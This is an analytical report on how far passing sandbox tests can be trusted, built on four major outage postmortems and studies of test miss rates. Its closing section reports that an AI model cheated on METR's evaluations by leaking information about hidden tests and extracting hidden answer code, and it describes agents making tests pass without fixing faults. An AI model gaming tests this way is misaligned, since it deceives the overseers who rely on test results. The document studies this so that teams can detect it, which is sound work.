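Connections to Microsoft 365 go through gateway servers, which forward them to services such as Exchange Online, the company's email platform. In July 2026 Microsoft began rolling out its own fix for these servers, and the fix contained a latent defect. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) says that the defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online uses and that the standard version of Windows doesn't have it.

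The defect was lock contention, which iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains as many tasks queuing for one shared resource. Lock contention is worse on servers with many cores, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each connection occupies one core for 100 microseconds, and for 5 of those the core must hold a lock that only one core can hold at a time. The lock then limits the server to 200,000 connections a second, however many cores it has. A 16-core test machine runs out of cores at 160,000 a second, so even the heaviest test can't reach the lock's limit. A 64-core production server has enough cores for 640,000 a second, so if connections arrive faster than 200,000 a second, they pile up behind the lock until the server stops responding.

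Microsoft's load tests used mostly older machines with fewer cores. The company also blamed the "traffic mix" in its labs, in a statement quoted in ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026).

The defect did no harm for more than three months. It surfaced, according to Microsoft, when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak, all at the same time. In the invented example, suppose an ordinary peak brings each server 140,000 connections a second and Teams adds a quarter, making 175,000. If instead 14% of the servers are out of service and there is no Teams traffic, each remaining server gets about 163,000. Both figures are below the lock's limit. With both conditions at once, each remaining server gets about 203,000 and begins to fail.

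According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out, and at 01:07 UTC on 12 November Teams switched automatically to a gateway it shared with Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service. The gateways kept working for another 15 hours, until the North American peak, when the outage began at 16:20. As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent their connections to the remaining servers, which then failed too. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage but didn't, because of what Microsoft called a separate issue.

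Microsoft changed part of its explanation between its preliminary findings and its final report. Charles Lamanna, the executive vice president who summarised the preliminary findings, attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated issue on the previous day, as Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reported. The final report, which 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) says replaces the preliminary one, attributes it to planned maintenance, and IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft was deploying the latest version of the service at the time. This matters to an approver because releasing one change helped to trigger a fault in another. Lamanna also said that more than 80% of servers across the fleet were unresponsive at the worst point, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), a summary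 of the final report, gives that figure for North America.

Microsoft could have afforded a more revealing test. The defect acts inside a single server, so a lab would need one machine of the newest type and enough simulated connections to overload it, which costs little for a company that already runs load tests. But the newer hardware alone might not have been enough. If the newer servers were in service throughout those three months, they handled ordinary traffic without trouble, and a test that replayed ordinary traffic on one of them would have passed. The tester in the example has to go past 200,000 connections a second, although traffic has never exceeded 140,000.

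There were good reasons to test that far. Microsoft treats a shift of Teams traffic as part of normal operations and takes servers out of service for routine deployments, so a tester could have tried the two together at peak load. The spread of the failure would have been harder to reproduce. The gateway has thousands of capacity units, and Lamanna didn't describe the issue that let the failure spread between them, so outsiders can't tell whether a small copy would have reproduced the spread.

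Microsoft found no problem while releasing the fix over several weeks, or while running it worldwide for more than three months afterward. Three months include about 65 weekday peaks, and by the rule of three, that many peaks without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5% per peak. Even that bound applies only to days like those already seen, so it did not cover 12 November, which was different.

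The long delay also slowed the repair. Lamanna wrote that the usual rollback and feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on or off without a new release) could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old. An automatic rollback like Intercom's would have restored a version that also had the defect. Engineers had to build an update that returned the code to its earlier state, then take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and put it back. Microsoft had reversed the change on part of its capacity by 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began. The waiting traffic overloaded servers that came back too early.

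Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists Microsoft's planned repairs, most of which limit how far a failure can spread. They include smaller failure zones, a partitioned gateway and a change in how Teams traffic responds to failures. The company also wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide release within an hour. IBTimes UK reports that an urgent fix in a separate incident had taken five to six days to reach all regions. Faster release would help in an emergency, but it leaves little time for a canary release.

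### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud uses a component named Service Control to check requests against quota policies, which limit how much of a service a customer can use. Google added new code to Service Control and released it region by region. The code did not properly handle missing data, but only a particular kind of policy change could trigger it. No such change arrived during the release, so the failing code path "was never exercised during this rollout", according to a Google statement quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025).

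At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into the database tables that Service Control reads. The database copied the change around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use the missing data, and crashed, then crashed again each time it restarted. BTW Media (2025) dates the outage from 10:51 to 18:18 and counts more than 50 affected services. Most regions recovered within two hours, once Google bypassed the quota checks, but an overloaded database kept the us-central1 region down for longer.

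Google believes a feature flag would have prevented this outage. In its report, which Ventrata (2025) partly reprints on its status page, Google claims that with a flag the issue "would have been caught in staging". Google normally uses these flags to turn a feature on gradually, by region and by project, starting with its own internal projects.

The claim is plausible, but it holds only if the staging tests included a policy with blank fields. A flag controls who runs the new code, not what data the code receives. The blank fields were an accident, so a tester who wrote only complete policies would have seen the code pass in staging with or without a flag. The flag would have helped more surely in production, because if Google had switched the feature on in one region, the faulty policy would have crashed Service Control only in that region.

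A sandbox test could have revealed this fault in a few minutes with one copy of Service Control. Testers could have left out each field of a policy in turn and checked that the program reported an error instead of crashing. This doesn't require real customers, heavy traffic or unusual hardware. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis June 12 2025* (2025), an outside account by a network-monitoring company, also describes the new code as dormant until a specific policy change activated it.

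The rollout by region had limited value for the same reason. None of the requests that Service Control handled in the first region used the new code path. With no trials of that path, the rule of three gives no bound on its failure rate. An engineer looking at healthy error rates would have had no sign that the path was unused unless the release tools also showed which parts of the new code had run.

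Google had a second chance to catch the fault, by releasing the policy data in stages. Despite its own guidance on canaries, Google sent the data to every region at nearly the same time, a common cause of correlated failure. BTW Media's *One Policy, Every Region* calls the failure architectural because Google released the program in stages but not the data.

The outage also weakened other companies' safeguards. According to BTW Media, existing machines and data streams at Google's customers mostly kept running, but the interfaces for inspecting, changing, scaling or recovering them were widely impaired. A team that had approved a risky change that morning because it expected to be able to roll back within minutes might have been unable to do so.

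### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. New versions of the program go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification for Windows. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out content files, which list patterns of suspicious activity for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that these files are configuration data, not code. The certification tests use the files current at the time, so later files never go through them.

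In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor with a new template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. As long as the pattern for the 21st field was a wildcard, which matches anything, the sensor did not use the missing value.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* says the company released a new file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 as part of its regular operations. One pattern in the file had a specific criterion in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified CrowdStrike's sensor of relevant activity, the sensor looked for a 21st item in a list of 20, read an invalid memory address, and crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows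 systems went into reboot loops.

CrowdStrike had tested the template several times. Its automated tests ran a fixed set of 12 cases on every supported version of Windows. Engineers had selected the data for these cases by hand and used a wildcard in the 21st field each time, so repeating the tests would only have produced more passes. The template also passed a stress test on a variety of operating systems and workloads. That test used a pattern that matched any possible value, because CrowdStrike wanted to see how the sensor coped with a large number of matches. The pattern made the test severe, but it also kept the sensor from reaching the fault. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about tests under heavy load applied here.

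A program named the Content Validator then checked the new patterns in the July file. It passed them because its checks were based on the sensor supplying all 21 values listed in the template's definition. An error in the sensor's code meant that it supplied only 20, and the validator did not run the patterns in the sensor.

Earlier releases did not predict the failure either. CrowdStrike had already sent out several files that used the template, and its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says they performed as expected in production. An approver who counted those releases would have seen no failures with this kind of file, but all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field. The July file was the first without one, and that difference triggered the outage.

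Testing each of the 21 fields once, with a specific criterion instead of a wildcard in that field, would have found the fault. The last of those 21 tests would have crashed the test machine, so there was no need to try all of the about two million combinations of wildcards and specific criteria. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike developed a check that compares the number of fields in the definition with the number that the code supplies. It has since added tests of each field with a specific criterion for every template.

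An even simpler precaution would have been to load the July file on a Windows computer before sending it to customers. CrowdStrike had tested the first pattern for each template in a running sensor, but the Content Validator only inspected the July file. The file had therefore never passed a test, if a pass means a successful sandbox run. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern in a running sensor.

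CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for these files either, and added one afterwards. New patterns now go to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups, and CrowdStrike waits at each step to collect data from the sensors. Customers can also choose where and when to accept the files. A canary would have worked well for the July file, because machines crashed soon after receiving it. A first step of 1% would have reached about 80,000 of the 8 million machines, and engineers could have stopped there. Those 80,000 would still have been hard to fix, because a rollback can't easily reach a computer that won't finish starting.

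### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that traffic for those addresses should come to it. If Cloudflare withdraws the announcement, traffic has no route to the customer's site. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how the company mistakenly withdrew the announcements for about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of all the prefixes customers had brought.

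Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove prefixes, which its staff had done by hand. Engineers wrote a task that would run at intervals, request the prefixes awaiting deletion from Cloudflare's address system, and delete them. The request included the parameter *pending_delete* but gave it no value. The receiving code applied that filter only if the parameter had a value, and otherwise returned every prefix. The task then began deleting all of them, along with the settings that tied them to Cloudflare's products.

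The change was part of a Cloudflare reliability programme to replace risky manual work with safe automation. *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, begins by noting that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to an incident. An approver might easily trust such a change more than usual.

Cloudflare had tested the process customers would follow to manage prefixes, and both the tests and the code review went well. But no test covered a task that acted on customers' data without anyone asking it to. Tuber and Trumic say that the staging data matched production's as closely as possible but not closely enough, and that the mock data was also inadequate, without saying how. The mock data may have contained only prefixes due for deletion, in which case a faulty request that returned every prefix would have looked correct.

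A sandbox test with only two prefixes would have caught the bug if a tester had marked one for deletion, run the task and checked that the other was still there. A dry run would have worked nearly as well, because an approver would probably have stopped the change after seeing a list of more than 4,000 prefixes to delete. There was time to do either, since engineers merged the code on 5 February and it reached production 15 days later.

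Cloudflare's error was in one line, so a limit on the size of a change, like Intercom's, offers little protection against it. Intercom also leaves critical database work to people, but people reviewed Cloudflare's change and missed the error. To catch it, a reviewer had to know how the receiving code treated an empty value, which isn't visible in that line.

The task started deleting prefixes at 17:56 UTC, ten minutes after the release. At 18:13, engineers began looking into errors on one of Cloudflare's own websites, and at 18:46 one of them stopped the task. It deleted about 22 prefixes a minute and would have needed more than three hours to delete all 4,306, so three quarters of the customers' prefixes were never deleted. Cloudflare attributes this to applying the change gradually. But there was no check between steps, and every change to the address system took effect across the network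 at once, so this was not a staged rollout in the usual sense.

A limit on the number of deletions would have helped more than the slow pace did. If the task had needed a person's confirmation after deleting 50 prefixes, it would have stopped in under three minutes. Cloudflare plans a similar safeguard, a circuit breaker that halts changes made too quickly or too broadly. Cloudflare's *Post Mortem* page also reports that the company has since built tools for safer configuration changes.

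Stopping the task didn't restore the deleted data. Some customers could announce their prefixes again from Cloudflare's dashboard, and engineers restored about 800 prefixes by around 20:20. Roughly 300 others had lost their product settings from Cloudflare's servers, and engineers had to restore those by hand, which took until 23:03. (Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its own timeline runs for an hour less.)

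### What a rule of "approve on a pass" would have done

Microsoft's fix, Google's new code and Cloudflare's task each got through whatever checks the company had. A team that approved every change with a clean sandbox result would have released all three, because none of the sandboxes contained the condition that triggered the outage.

Whether the rule would have prevented the CrowdStrike outage depends on what counts as a pass. If the Content Validator's approval is enough, the file is released. If a pass requires running the file on a Windows machine, the test crashes the machine and the file fails. For the Google outage, it depends on whether the rule covers policy data. If the rule covers only code, nobody tests the data. If every change to production data needs a run against a copy of Service Control, the crash happens in the sandbox. The strict version of the rule would therefore have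 prevented two of the four outages, and the loose version none. Before a team approves AI-written changes on a pass, it has to decide what counts as a pass and which changes need one, because an AI agent can produce settings and data files as easily as code.

A missing test is easy to name after an outage, so it's fairer to ask whether a team with good habits would have written it beforehand. CrowdStrike's testers needed to try each field with a specific value, Google's needed to leave fields blank, and Cloudflare's needed to include records that a deletion should leave alone. Many engineers already have these habits, and an AI tool could write such tests in bulk. Microsoft's testers needed more foresight, because they had to combine newer hardware with a load that production had not yet seen. A team with all these habits would still be vulnerable to kinds of mistakes that nobody had thought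 of.

Still, none of the four faults depended on something only the live system could supply, such as a real customer's behaviour or another company's failure. In that respect, these outages support building better sandboxes. They give much less support to relying on existing ones, because all four companies had serious testing and plenty of money to spend on it. Canaries also have a mixed record. A canary for data would have contained the failures at Google and CrowdStrike, and a first batch of 1% of prefixes at Cloudflare would have withdrawn 43 of them instead of 1,100. At Microsoft, a careful staged rollout did not reveal the fault.

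| | Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Google Cloud, June 2025 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | A fix to gateway servers | New quota code, then a policy with blank fields | A content file with a specific criterion in the 21st field | A recurring task that deletes customers' prefixes |
| What had the company tested? | Performance under load, mostly on older machines with fewer cores | The code, in a regional rollout that never ran the new path | The template, always with a wildcard in the 21st field | The process a customer follows, but not the task acting alone |
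| How did production differ? | More cores, added Teams traffic, 14% of capacity missing, peak load | A policy with blank fields | A pattern that needed the missing 21st value | The task ran unprompted on every customer's prefixes |
| Could an affordable sandbox have shown it? | Probably, with a newer server and a load above the normal peak | Yes, with one incomplete policy | Yes, with one Windows machine | Yes, with two prefixes |
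| Did a staged rollout show it? | No, despite several weeks of staged release | No, because the code's stages missed the trigger and the data had no stages | There was none for content files | There was none, though slow deletion limited the harm |
| What would "approve on a pass" have done? | Released the fix | Released the code, and stopped the policy only if data also needed a sandbox run | Released the file on the validator's approval, or stopped it if a pass required running it | Released the task |

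## How often testing before release could have caught the failure

For three of the four outages, engineers can name an easy test that would have exposed the fault, and they probably can for Microsoft's too. But postmortems can't show that sandboxes miss most harmful changes, or that better tests would prevent most outages, because companies write postmortems only about harmful changes that got through. Google's *Testing for Reliability* points out that when a test blocks a release, the bug never reaches production and engineers repair the source code. Nobody writes a postmortem about that bug, or about the changes that passed the same tests and worked.

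### One outage record, two miss rates

Suppose two companies each released 1,000 changes last year, and at each company ten of those changes caused an outage.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes that the sandbox stopped | 190 | 10 |
| Harmful changes that passed and caused outages | 10 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 50% |
| Sound changes that passed | 990 | 990 |
| Chance of harm after a pass | 1% | 1% |

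The twenty postmortems don't show which company has the better sandbox, and neither does the chance that a change causes harm after passing, which is 1% at both. Company B does as well as company A only because its authors rarely submit harmful changes. If each company adopted an AI tool that wrote 1,000 more changes, 100 of them harmful, the tool would cause 5 outages at company A and 50 at company B.

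*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a larger collection of postmortems, has the same gap. Its 950 public incident reports from Atlassian, Google Cloud, GitHub, Azure and Google Workspace all describe failures in production. The counts also depend on what each company chooses to publish. Atlassian accounts for 429 of the reports and Azure for 120, but Azure is probably not more than three times as reliable.

Conclusions drawn from postmortems can also be misleading. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) considers whether readers remember the write-ups that mention a configuration change and forget the others. Configuration changes may also cause more incidents simply because there are more of them. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) reports that Facebook updated its site's configuration thousands of times a day, so configuration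 could play a part in many incidents there even if each change were very safe.

Bug records have the opposite problem, because testing caught most of the bugs in them. Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, call this survivorship bias, since researchers end up designing testing tools around the faults that tools already catch. To study the bugs that testing missed, they collected bug fixes from open-source C, C++ and Java projects and sorted them by whether the bug was found before or after release. For example, a report with steps to reproduce the problem counted as found after release, and a report that mentioned a failed automated test counted as found before. This gave them 7,128 bugs found after release and 186,392 found before.

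The 3.7% of these bugs that escaped is a poor estimate of how often testing misses the harmful changes that an approver worries about. The sorting program threw out unclear cases, and when people checked 400 of its decisions, they found 12 mistakes. That is 3%, almost as large as the escaped share itself. If all the mistakes were escaped bugs that the program had counted as caught, the true share would be nearly 7%. The records also leave out latent defects and include many bugs too small to cause an outage.

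In the C and C++ projects, a bug found after release was in older code than a bug found before release about four times in five. This may be partly because the rare conditions that expose faults have had more time to occur in old code.

### What a few machines can reproduce

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, chose their failures more systematically than a collection of postmortems allows. They studied five widely used distributed systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. From each project's bug records, they took severe failures reported since 2010, dropped those where the same person had reported and handled the bug (a sign that it came up in testing), and picked about 40 at random from each project, for a total of 198. They read the discussion, logs and code for each failure and reproduced 73 of them.

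Three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, although most had happened on much larger installations. A unit test, which is a small automated test of one part of the code, was enough for 77%. None of the failures depended on the particular contents of users' data. Only one needed large scale, appearing when more than 1,024 clients connected at once. Hardware would therefore rarely be the obstacle to building a better sandbox.

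Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures they studied were certain to happen whenever the right events occurred in the right order. Since these failures had escaped testing, either the tests didn't include those events in that order or no check noticed the failure. Repeating the same tests would therefore not have caught them, but somebody could have written new tests that did.

### Whether anyone would have written the test

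Reproducing a failure that engineers understand is much easier than finding it beforehand. In one HDFS failure, a user uploads a block of data while only one storage machine is running. The system labels the block version 100 and lists it as needing a second copy. The user then adds to the block, which becomes version 101, but the list still has version 100. When a second machine starts, the first does not copy the block to it because the versions don't match, so the data stays on one machine. A test of this would take seconds to run, but its author would have had to think of uploading data, adding to it and starting a second machine, in that order.

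Most of the failures (77%) required more than one event, and in 88% of those the order mattered. Yuan and colleagues sort the events into nine types, so there are 729 possible sequences of three types. If each type of event could happen to any of 20 blocks or machines, there would be nearly six million sequences. Also, 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time, so a newly created sandbox would miss them.

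Testing before release seems more likely to have caught the 48 catastrophic failures, in which all or most users lost their service or their data. In 92% of these, the software detected an error that need not have been serious, then handled it wrongly. Some handlers ignored the error or shut down every machine because of it. In one MapReduce failure, the handler contained only a log message and the comment "TODO", and a rare restart hung jobs across a cluster of 4,000 machines. Such obvious mistakes caused 35% of the catastrophic failures. Any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed another 23%.

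Together these make 58%, the figure the paper's title is based on. A tester could have found them by listing every error handler in the code and forcing each one to run, without having to imagine rare sequences of events. But that is only 28 of 48 failures, and with a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%.

Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program, Aspirator, that searches code for the obvious mistakes. They estimate that it would have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures, but they had the benefit of hindsight because they based its rules on those same failures. In a fairer trial, they used it to look for unknown mistakes in nine systems, and it reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices. Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the 500. This is evidence that people can find such faults before they cause an outage, although nobody knows how many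 of the 143 would ever have caused one.

How people describe outages also depends on whether they count every test that could exist or only the tests somebody would have written. Mytton, who compiled data on cloud outages for his blog, says the bugs behind them are sometimes due to poor testing but mostly due to timing problems or unexpected situations that trigger unusual code paths. But an error handler is an unusual code path that a tester can trigger on purpose, so many of the outages he attributes to timing or unexpected situations may belong under poor testing.

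### Incidents inside cloud companies

Yuan and colleagues studied five systems that other organisations install. An approver at a company that runs its own service may learn more from *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, in which Liu, Lu and colleagues studied Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. According to a 2019 summary under the same title, the sample was every high-severity incident between March and September 2018 whose root cause was a software bug. There were 112, about 40% of all high-severity incidents in the period. The most common kind, Mytton notes, was failing to detect or handle the failure of some component. This agrees with the finding about error handlers, in a very different setting, and supports the claim that tests of failure handling would expose many of these bugs. But Azure's engineers had presumably heard that advice before 2018, and these bugs still reached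 production.

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines severe incidents at Microsoft Teams. According to Satarin's (2023) slides summarising the paper, the study excluded about 35% of the incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem, which left 152. Bugs in code caused 27.0% of these, mistakes in deployment 13.2%, and bugs in configuration 12.5%. The other 47% came from failed dependencies, infrastructure, databases, networks and authentication. Many in this last group may not have started with a change that anyone at Teams approved, and an outage at another company shouldn't count towards a sandbox's miss rate.

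Ghosh and colleagues also classified what automation might have helped. For 32% of the incidents it was some form of testing, and for another 32% the answer was unclear, so testing accounts for nearly half of the incidents with a clear answer. But when they classified the lessons that teams had learned, better testing came up in only 9.9% of incidents. All these judgements were made after the investigation, so they bear on whether a test could have exposed the fault. Some of the more specific advice rests on few cases. For example, they recommend rigorous testing of configuration because engineers resolved nine of the 19 configuration bugs (47%) with a rollback, which suggests that the bugs came from recent changes.

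The more recent *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) also starts from production failures. It follows severe incidents in services that run AI models from detection through diagnosis and repair to the postmortem. Such a study can improve the response to failures, but it can't show how many harmful changes earlier tests stopped.

### Valid settings and mixed versions

Facebook's configuration changes went through four safeguards. Programs checked the new values against rules, a colleague reviewed the change, automated tests ran in a sandbox if the change affected the website or apps, and a canary test applied the new setting to, for example, 20 servers and then a cluster of thousands. *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a translated digest of the paper by Continuous Delivery 2.0, reports that 16% of the company's high-impact incidents over three months still involved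 configuration. These included easily detected mistakes such as typos, load problems that are hard to predict, and incidents whose real cause was in the code. In one case, an engineer released a change that the canary test had rejected, which exposed a timing bug.

A valid new setting can trigger a failure by turning on code that was already faulty. Of the failures Yuan and colleagues studied, 23% involved a configuration change, and the setting was wrong in only 30% of those cases. Most of the others were valid changes that enabled rarely used features. So about one failure in six involved a correct setting, which no rule about permitted values would have rejected.

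A program that checks settings before release can catch only some of the wrong ones. *An empirical study on configuration errors in commercial and open source systems* (2011) found that between 38% and 54% of mistaken parameters, depending on the system, broke a clear format or rule that a program could check. But between 22% and 57% of configuration errors involved settings outside the system, sometimes on other machines, and a sandbox that contains only that system won't include those settings. Meta responded to such limits partly by testing in production. Its paper *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes a tool that lets a developer override a setting on a few targets, so that real workloads can expose bugs that may not appear in a sandbox.

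Upgrades cause a similar problem. During a staged rollout, old and new versions run side by side and exchange data, while a sandbox often has the new version on every machine. Suppose the online shop's new version stores order dates in a different format. Every test passes in staging, and then the first canary server writes a date that the 99 old servers can't read. The canary could then affect customers on servers that haven't changed. One of the Facebook incidents happened this way, when program code and a configuration format were released separately and didn't match. Bugs in data formats are also one of the main groups in the Azure study. Engineers can reproduce the mixture in a sandbox with little extra work by upgrading half its machines and running the tests again.

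### Overloads that outlast their cause

Some overloads start only when a sudden fault hits a heavily loaded system, and they continue even after the fault is repaired. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Clients give up after two seconds and retry once, but the server still processes the abandoned requests. A brief fault leaves 5,000 requests waiting, so each new request waits five seconds and its client sends a duplicate. Now 1,600 requests arrive every second, the queue grows by 600 a second, and every answer comes too late to be useful. In a sandbox that sends 400 requests a second, duplicates raise the total only to 800, and the queue clears in about 20 seconds.

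*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a position paper, blames repeated requests for the length of two outages in 2025. In Google's June outage, copies of Service Control restarted together without spacing out their requests, which overloaded regional databases. In October, a timing bug in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, started an outage, and clients' repeated requests extended it from 15 hours to 17. The paper also calls the mass restart the root cause at Google, which seems too strong, because most regions recovered within two hours. A sandbox can reproduce such overloads, but only if testers bring the load close to production level and then break something, and few teams routinely do both at once.

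### A range for the invisible share

These studies can't give the miss rate, but they do help estimate what share of escaped failures could not be seen in the sandbox. For current sandboxes, the best estimate is three quarters, the share of failures that were certain to happen given the right events. This may be slightly high, because in a few cases the trigger may have occurred in the sandbox without any check detecting the failure.

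A quarter to a half seems a reasonable estimate of the share of failures that a good sandbox would miss, if it were one a company could afford. The lower end comes from the 23% of failures that Yuan and colleagues could not reduce to a unit test. The upper end is more of a guess. Cloud services depend on more outside machines and companies than installed software does, and in the configuration study up to 57% of errors involved settings outside the system.

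To turn these into shares of all harmful changes, multiply by the miss rate:

| Miss rate | Invisible to the sandbox as it is | Invisible to a good, affordable sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1–3% |
| 20% | 15% | 5–10% |
| 60% | 45% | 15–30% |

Having few outages isn't enough reason for a company to choose the top row, since company B in the earlier example had few outages and missed half its harmful changes. A cautious company without its own measurements might assume that its current sandbox can't detect 15% to 45% of harmful changes. If 5% of its changes are harmful, a change still has a 0.8% to 2.3% chance of being harmful no matter how many times it has passed. The estimate depends heavily on one sample of 198 failures, in software that people wrote before AI coding tools existed.

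### How a company could measure its own miss rate

The easiest place to start is a log of what each stage caught. Suppose a company's sandbox stopped 80 changes last year, its canaries caught another 12, and 3 caused outages. The sandbox missed 15 harmful changes, because the 12 that the canaries caught had passed it too. Some of the 80 it stopped were probably false alarms. If one in eight was, the sandbox stopped 70 harmful changes, and its miss rate is 15 in 85, or 18%. Counting only the outages as misses, and all 80 stopped changes as harmful, would give 3 in 83, or under 4%.

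Finding the false alarms requires establishing what was really wrong with each stopped change. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the automated checks that run during its rollouts. Every day, a program combines the checks' verdicts with what happened to each release afterwards and with evidence of whether the checks were right, such as whether engineers tried the same change again after a rollback. Meta uses the results to estimate how often each check raises a false alarm and how often it catches a real problem. Within a year, a series of improvements cut the false alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers then classified 500 randomly chosen failures themselves and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low.

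A log can't include harmful changes that nobody has noticed yet. To estimate those, engineers can write changes they know to be harmful, block them from reaching production, and submit them to the sandbox like any others. If 20 of 50 planted faults pass, the miss rate is about 40%, though with so few faults it could be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Rerunning those 20 ten times each helps show which ones passed by chance. If the sandbox catches 4 in the reruns, 16 remain. Engineers can then check whether each remaining fault was ever triggered in the sandbox. If 3 were triggered and no check detected them, the other 13 are invisible to the sandbox, so the invisible share is 26% (13 of 50).

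The result depends on which faults testers plant. Testers will mostly think of mistakes that their tests already cover, so it is better for somebody else to choose the faults. Old outages are a good source, but engineers usually add a test for the exact fault after an outage, so the sandbox will easily catch it the second time. Engineers should switch those tests off for the trial or use faults from other companies' postmortems. They should also plant faults in code, configuration and infrastructure separately, since each has its own miss rate.

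Defects can go unnoticed for months, as Microsoft's did, so a company should calculate the log's miss rate for changes that have been in production for at least six months, and recalculate it after each outage traced to an old defect.

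## Whether AI authorship and novelty make a pass weaker evidence

A miss rate that a company estimated from last year's log and planted faults may no longer hold if people wrote most of last year's changes and AI agents write most of this year's. With 1,000 changes, *q* at 5% and *m* at 20%, the sandbox stops 40 harmful changes and passes 10. If AI doubles *q*, the sandbox stops 80 and passes 20, and engineers notice the extra failures. If AI doubles *m* instead, the sandbox stops 30 and passes 20. The chance of harm after a pass rises to a little over 2% either way, but in the second case the test results look better than before.

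Most published evidence about AI-written code concerns *q*, but an approver has more need of evidence about *m*. There are several reasons to suspect that AI authorship raises *m*.

### Editing until the tests pass

A coding agent usually runs the tests, reads the error messages, edits its code and tries again until they all pass. The approver never sees the failed attempts. Running the same tests again in the sandbox adds very little evidence, except where the sandbox differs from the agent's own workspace.

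Human developers also edit until the tests pass, and trying again is not harmful in itself. If an agent takes on 1,000 tasks, its first attempt might be sound in 700, fail the tests in 280, and be harmful but pass in 20. Of the first attempts that pass, 2.8% are harmful. If the agent discarded each failure and started again with the same odds, the figure would stay at 2.8%. But agents usually repair the failed attempt, guided by an error message that describes what the test requires, which may not be what the user needs. If the agent repairs 240 of the failures properly and gets the other 40 to pass without fixing the fault, 60 of the 1,000 passing changes are harmful, or 6%. The fix for the emoji error that Scanlan described was a bad repair of this kind, because it removed the error by discarding customers' messages.

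The size of the problem depends on how often an agent passes the test without doing the job. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored these attempts.

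| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. But judging only by which runs passed would have given the model a horizon more than twenty times longer than METR's usual method does.

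An ordinary software project has no answer key to steal, so the rate of cheating there may be much lower. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task influence it. On the other hand, an agent in an ordinary project can often edit the tests, which may be easier than breaking into a hidden suite. METR counted only the cheating it detected, and it found more with this model than with any other public model it had tried on the same agent software. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that it did not change any conclusions as a result.)

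A team can check whether this is happening to its own changes by hiding some tests from the agent. If the agent's changes that pass the visible tests nearly always pass the hidden ones too, and do so as often as human-written changes, the agent isn't just writing code to satisfy the visible tests. The hidden tests have to be stored where the agent's account can't read them, as GPT-5.6 Sol has demonstrated.

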